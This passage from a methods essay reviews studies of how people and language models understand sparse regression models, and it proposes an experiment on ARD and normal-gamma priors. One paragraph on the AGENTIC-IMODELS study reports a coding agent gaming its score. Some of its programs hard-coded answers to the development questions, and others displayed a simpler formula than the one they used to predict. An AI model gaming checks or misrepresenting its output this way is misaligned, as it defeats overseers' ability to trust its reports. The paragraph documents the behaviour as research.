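Sparsity helped when people had to reproduce the model's output and the full version was too long to use. Cutting six weights to three matters less if readers can already work with six or ignore the small ones. Choosing a model or correcting its errors also requires knowledge about the world that the coefficients do not contain.

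The apartment formula was the whole model, whereas the weights and trees in Rawshan and colleagues' study only approximated a neural network. The researchers selected cases so that every explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time. In practice, shorter explanations often agree less, so this design removed one of their main drawbacks.

### Simple models that people cannot predict

All these studies measured simplicity by counting terms or inputs. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this kind of simplicity is what makes a model predictable. The researchers assigned 1,250 people to 25 algorithms that rank political posts on social media, about 50 people to each. Participants saw a ranked feed but no description of the algorithm. After practice with feedback, they predicted which of two new posts the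 algorithm would rank higher.

According to the researchers' theory, people can predict an algorithm if it uses a concept that comes readily to mind, its behaviour forms a single idea, and it applies that idea as people would. People were 85% accurate in predicting the five algorithms that met all three conditions, and 54% accurate, barely better than guessing, in predicting the other twenty. Accuracy was 79.6% for the least predictable of the five and 61.6% for the most predictable of the twenty.

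Some of the hard algorithms were very simple, such as ranking posts by their number of first-person pronouns or by commas as a share of all punctuation. Others were easy despite being very complex, including one that ranked posts by a large language model's rating of their writing quality. The formula "likes minus twenty times retweets, all divided by views" was among the hard ones because its parts did not combine into one idea.

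These participants had to infer the rule from examples. If they had been told that the algorithm "ranks by number of commas", they could have predicted the results by counting. The experiment is therefore not evidence against showing people a short formula. It is more relevant to users who see only a model's outputs. It is also a warning to analysts that having few terms does not make a model predictable unless people would think of those terms. The researchers also chose which algorithms met the conditions and designed some to fail, so the clear difference between the two groups may not carry over to ordinary models.

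Participants sometimes predicted well for the wrong reason. Many who saw posts ranked by likes thought that retweets, replies or views were involved, and still did well because these counts are correlated. People can mistake one correlated term for another, just as a fitted equation can use one in place of another. Accurate simulation therefore does not show that a person knows which terms the model uses, and experimenters should ask participants about that separately.

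### The form of a short model

After choosing the terms, the analyst still has to decide how to present them. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, started from a classifier for loan defaults that multiplies 42 inputs together, each raised to its own power. On a logarithmic scale this is a linear model, and each power plays the part of a coefficient. They kept the seven inputs with the largest powers, which hardly affected accuracy. They then rewrote the seven-input model in three simpler forms:

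- The directional rule says only whether a high or low value of each input points to default.
- The scorecard gives each input a cut-off and a number of points.
- The tally counts how many of the cut-offs a case meets.

They did the same for a model of online fraud. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a model picks out rare cases. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.10 for loans and 0.09 for fraud.

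| Form | Loan default | Online fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 0.886 | 0.647 |
| Shortened formula | 0.885 | 0.647 |
| Directional rule | 0.642 | 0.639 |
| Scorecard | 0.329 | 0.333 |
| Tally | 0.300 | 0.291 |

Lumadjeng and colleagues showed the last four forms, without the accuracy figures, to 36 people, who rated them and answered questions about how a given input would affect the prediction. For every form, between 92% and 100% of the answers were correct. People rated all three rewritten forms as easier than the shortened formula. Among 14 people with a background in finance or risk, 57% of choices went to the directional rule. Among 20 AI researchers, 72% went to the scorecard or the tally, which had lost most of the model's accuracy.

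All four forms contained the same inputs, so the study does not test whether fewer terms help. It does show that ratings of ease can differ when measured comprehension hardly does, and that people may prefer a form that no longer does what the model does. The comprehension questions were also easy. In the directional rule for loans, high income points towards default, which a lender would probably find strange, but the researchers did not ask whether any term looked wrong. Knowing the direction of each input is also not enough to simulate the model, because the printed rule does not specify how to combine seven inputs when some point towards default and others away from it.

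With an ARD or normal-gamma prior, dropping weak terms may reduce accuracy only slightly, while rounding the remaining coefficients or splitting inputs into two categories can reduce it a great deal. It therefore makes sense to measure the accuracy of the version the reader sees.

### Language models as readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and a language model can answer hundreds of questions about a fitted model in minutes. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, wrote 200 such questions. The reader sees only the printed text of a fitted model, for example

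y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

and has to answer a question such as what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. The right answer is 5.97. Other questions ask which input matters most, or what value of an input would produce a given output. The score for a fitted model is the share of questions that the reader, usually GPT-4o, answers correctly.

Questions with few active inputs were not always easier. The table gives pass rates averaged over hundreds of models of many types.

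| Question | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Name the most important input | 97% |
| Predict the output, 12 inputs, all active | 24% |
| Predict the output, 15 inputs, 3 active | 23% |
| Predict the output, 20 inputs, 4 active | 35% |
| Predict the output, 7 to 9 inputs, all active (later set of questions) | 90% |
| Predict the output, 10 to 18 inputs, 3 or 4 active (later set of questions) | 58% |

"Active" refers to the equation that generated the data. A ridge regression fitted to 20 inputs still has 20 coefficients even if only four inputs matter, so the averages do not compare sparse fitted models with dense ones. The gap between 24% and 90% on questions where every input is active suggests that details such as the number of inputs and the error tolerance matter a lot.

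Singh and colleagues used the scores to improve the models automatically. A coding agent repeatedly rewrote the program that fits and prints a model, trying to raise both its accuracy and its score. Some of the resulting programs printed answers to the 43 questions used during development, and they did much worse on the 157 new ones. Others printed a simplified formula while predicting with a more precise one. One of these displayed a single slope for each input although its predictions followed a curve, so a reader could answer questions about the display correctly and still be wrong about the model.

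When four AI data-analysis systems had access to the better programs, another language model rated their analyses 8% to 73% higher across 13 datasets, using expert analyses as a reference. One run of the search also produced a model class called SparseBayesRidge. The name suggests an ARD-style prior, but language models rather than people read the model.

The scores agreed well across three language models, with the other two models' scores correlating at 0.83 and 0.85 with GPT-4o's. This does not show that the scores match people's performance, and Singh and colleagues say they don't know how well their measure reflects human understanding. A language model can read 20 coefficients without tiring, whereas people in the apartment study struggled with eight. As with automated ratings of single weights in a neural network, a language model is useful for discarding bad displays before the final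 test, which needs people.

### A test for ARD and normal-gamma models

An experiment on these priors needs data whose true terms are known, so that the researcher can tell when a participant has learned something false. The researcher can, for example, take a real table of apartments with 40 inputs, which keeps the natural correlations between them, and generate prices from an equation that uses five of the inputs. Participants are told that the prices come from an imaginary city. The researcher should generate about 20 datasets with different equations and fit every method to each, because results from only a few models may depend on their particular coefficients. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could not rule this out for the two models they used.

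The researcher would assign each participant at random to one of six displays.

| Display | What the participant sees | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | All 40 coefficients | How people cope with a dense model |
| ARD | The coefficients that survive | Whether ARD's own selection helps |
| Normal-gamma, full | All 40 posterior means with 95% intervals | Whether many small coefficients get in the way |
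| Normal-gamma, summarised | A short list chosen by Hahn and Carvalho's method, with intervals and the accuracy lost | Whether a separate selection step helps |
| Lasso | A list of the same length as the summary | Whether the prior adds anything beyond brevity |
| Prediction only | No coefficients | Whether any formula helps |

ARD's list would probably not be very short. If the inputs were uncorrelated, ARD would keep about 11 of the 35 empty terms, for a total of about 16. The apartment experiments suggest that 16 coefficients could be too many to help, which this design would test.

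Each participant would do four tasks:

1. Predict the model's output for new apartments, first with the display in view and then from memory.
2. Change one input so that the model's prediction reaches a given price.
3. Estimate prices with the model's predictions available, including a few apartments for which the model is badly wrong. Half of the participants give their own estimate first.
4. State, for each of ten inputs, the probability that it affects the price.

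For the first task, the researcher should measure people's errors against both the displayed formula and the model that makes the predictions, because the small coefficients left out of a short display can together shift the predictions. The time people take is also worth recording, since a display that lets them reach the same accuracy in half the time is an improvement.

The Brier score suits the fourth task. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which is 1 if the input is in the true equation and 0 if it isn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives 90% to an input with no effect scores 0.81, and someone who gives 50% scores 0.25. The ten inputs should include a pair of near-duplicates, only one of which is in the true equation. ARD often shows one of the two and removes the other, which can make people confident in the wrong one. The full normal-gamma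 display can show wide intervals for both, so it should lead to better scores if people read the intervals correctly. If they ignore the intervals, they won't benefit from the extra uncertainty that this prior retains.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 60% to 65%, at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 1,470 independent answers per display. But answers from the same person are not independent. If each person answers 20 questions and their answers have a correlation of 0.1, the number needed is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large, or about 4,250 answers from 213 people per display. Six displays would then need about 1,280 people, and somewhat more to allow for differences between datasets. The analysis should include separate effects for people, apartments and datasets, since Dinu and colleagues found that differences between the cases people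 judged were larger than almost all the effects of the explanations.

The first round could use members of the public, as most of these studies did. A second round should recruit people who would use the model, such as estate agents, because they may notice a strange term that others accept.

If ARD or the summarised normal-gamma model does better than ridge only on the simulation task, an analyst can recommend it for simulation, but not for catching errors or learning which inputs matter. If the lasso list of the same length does just as well on every task, the benefit comes from brevity, and the analyst can choose between the priors on statistical grounds alone.
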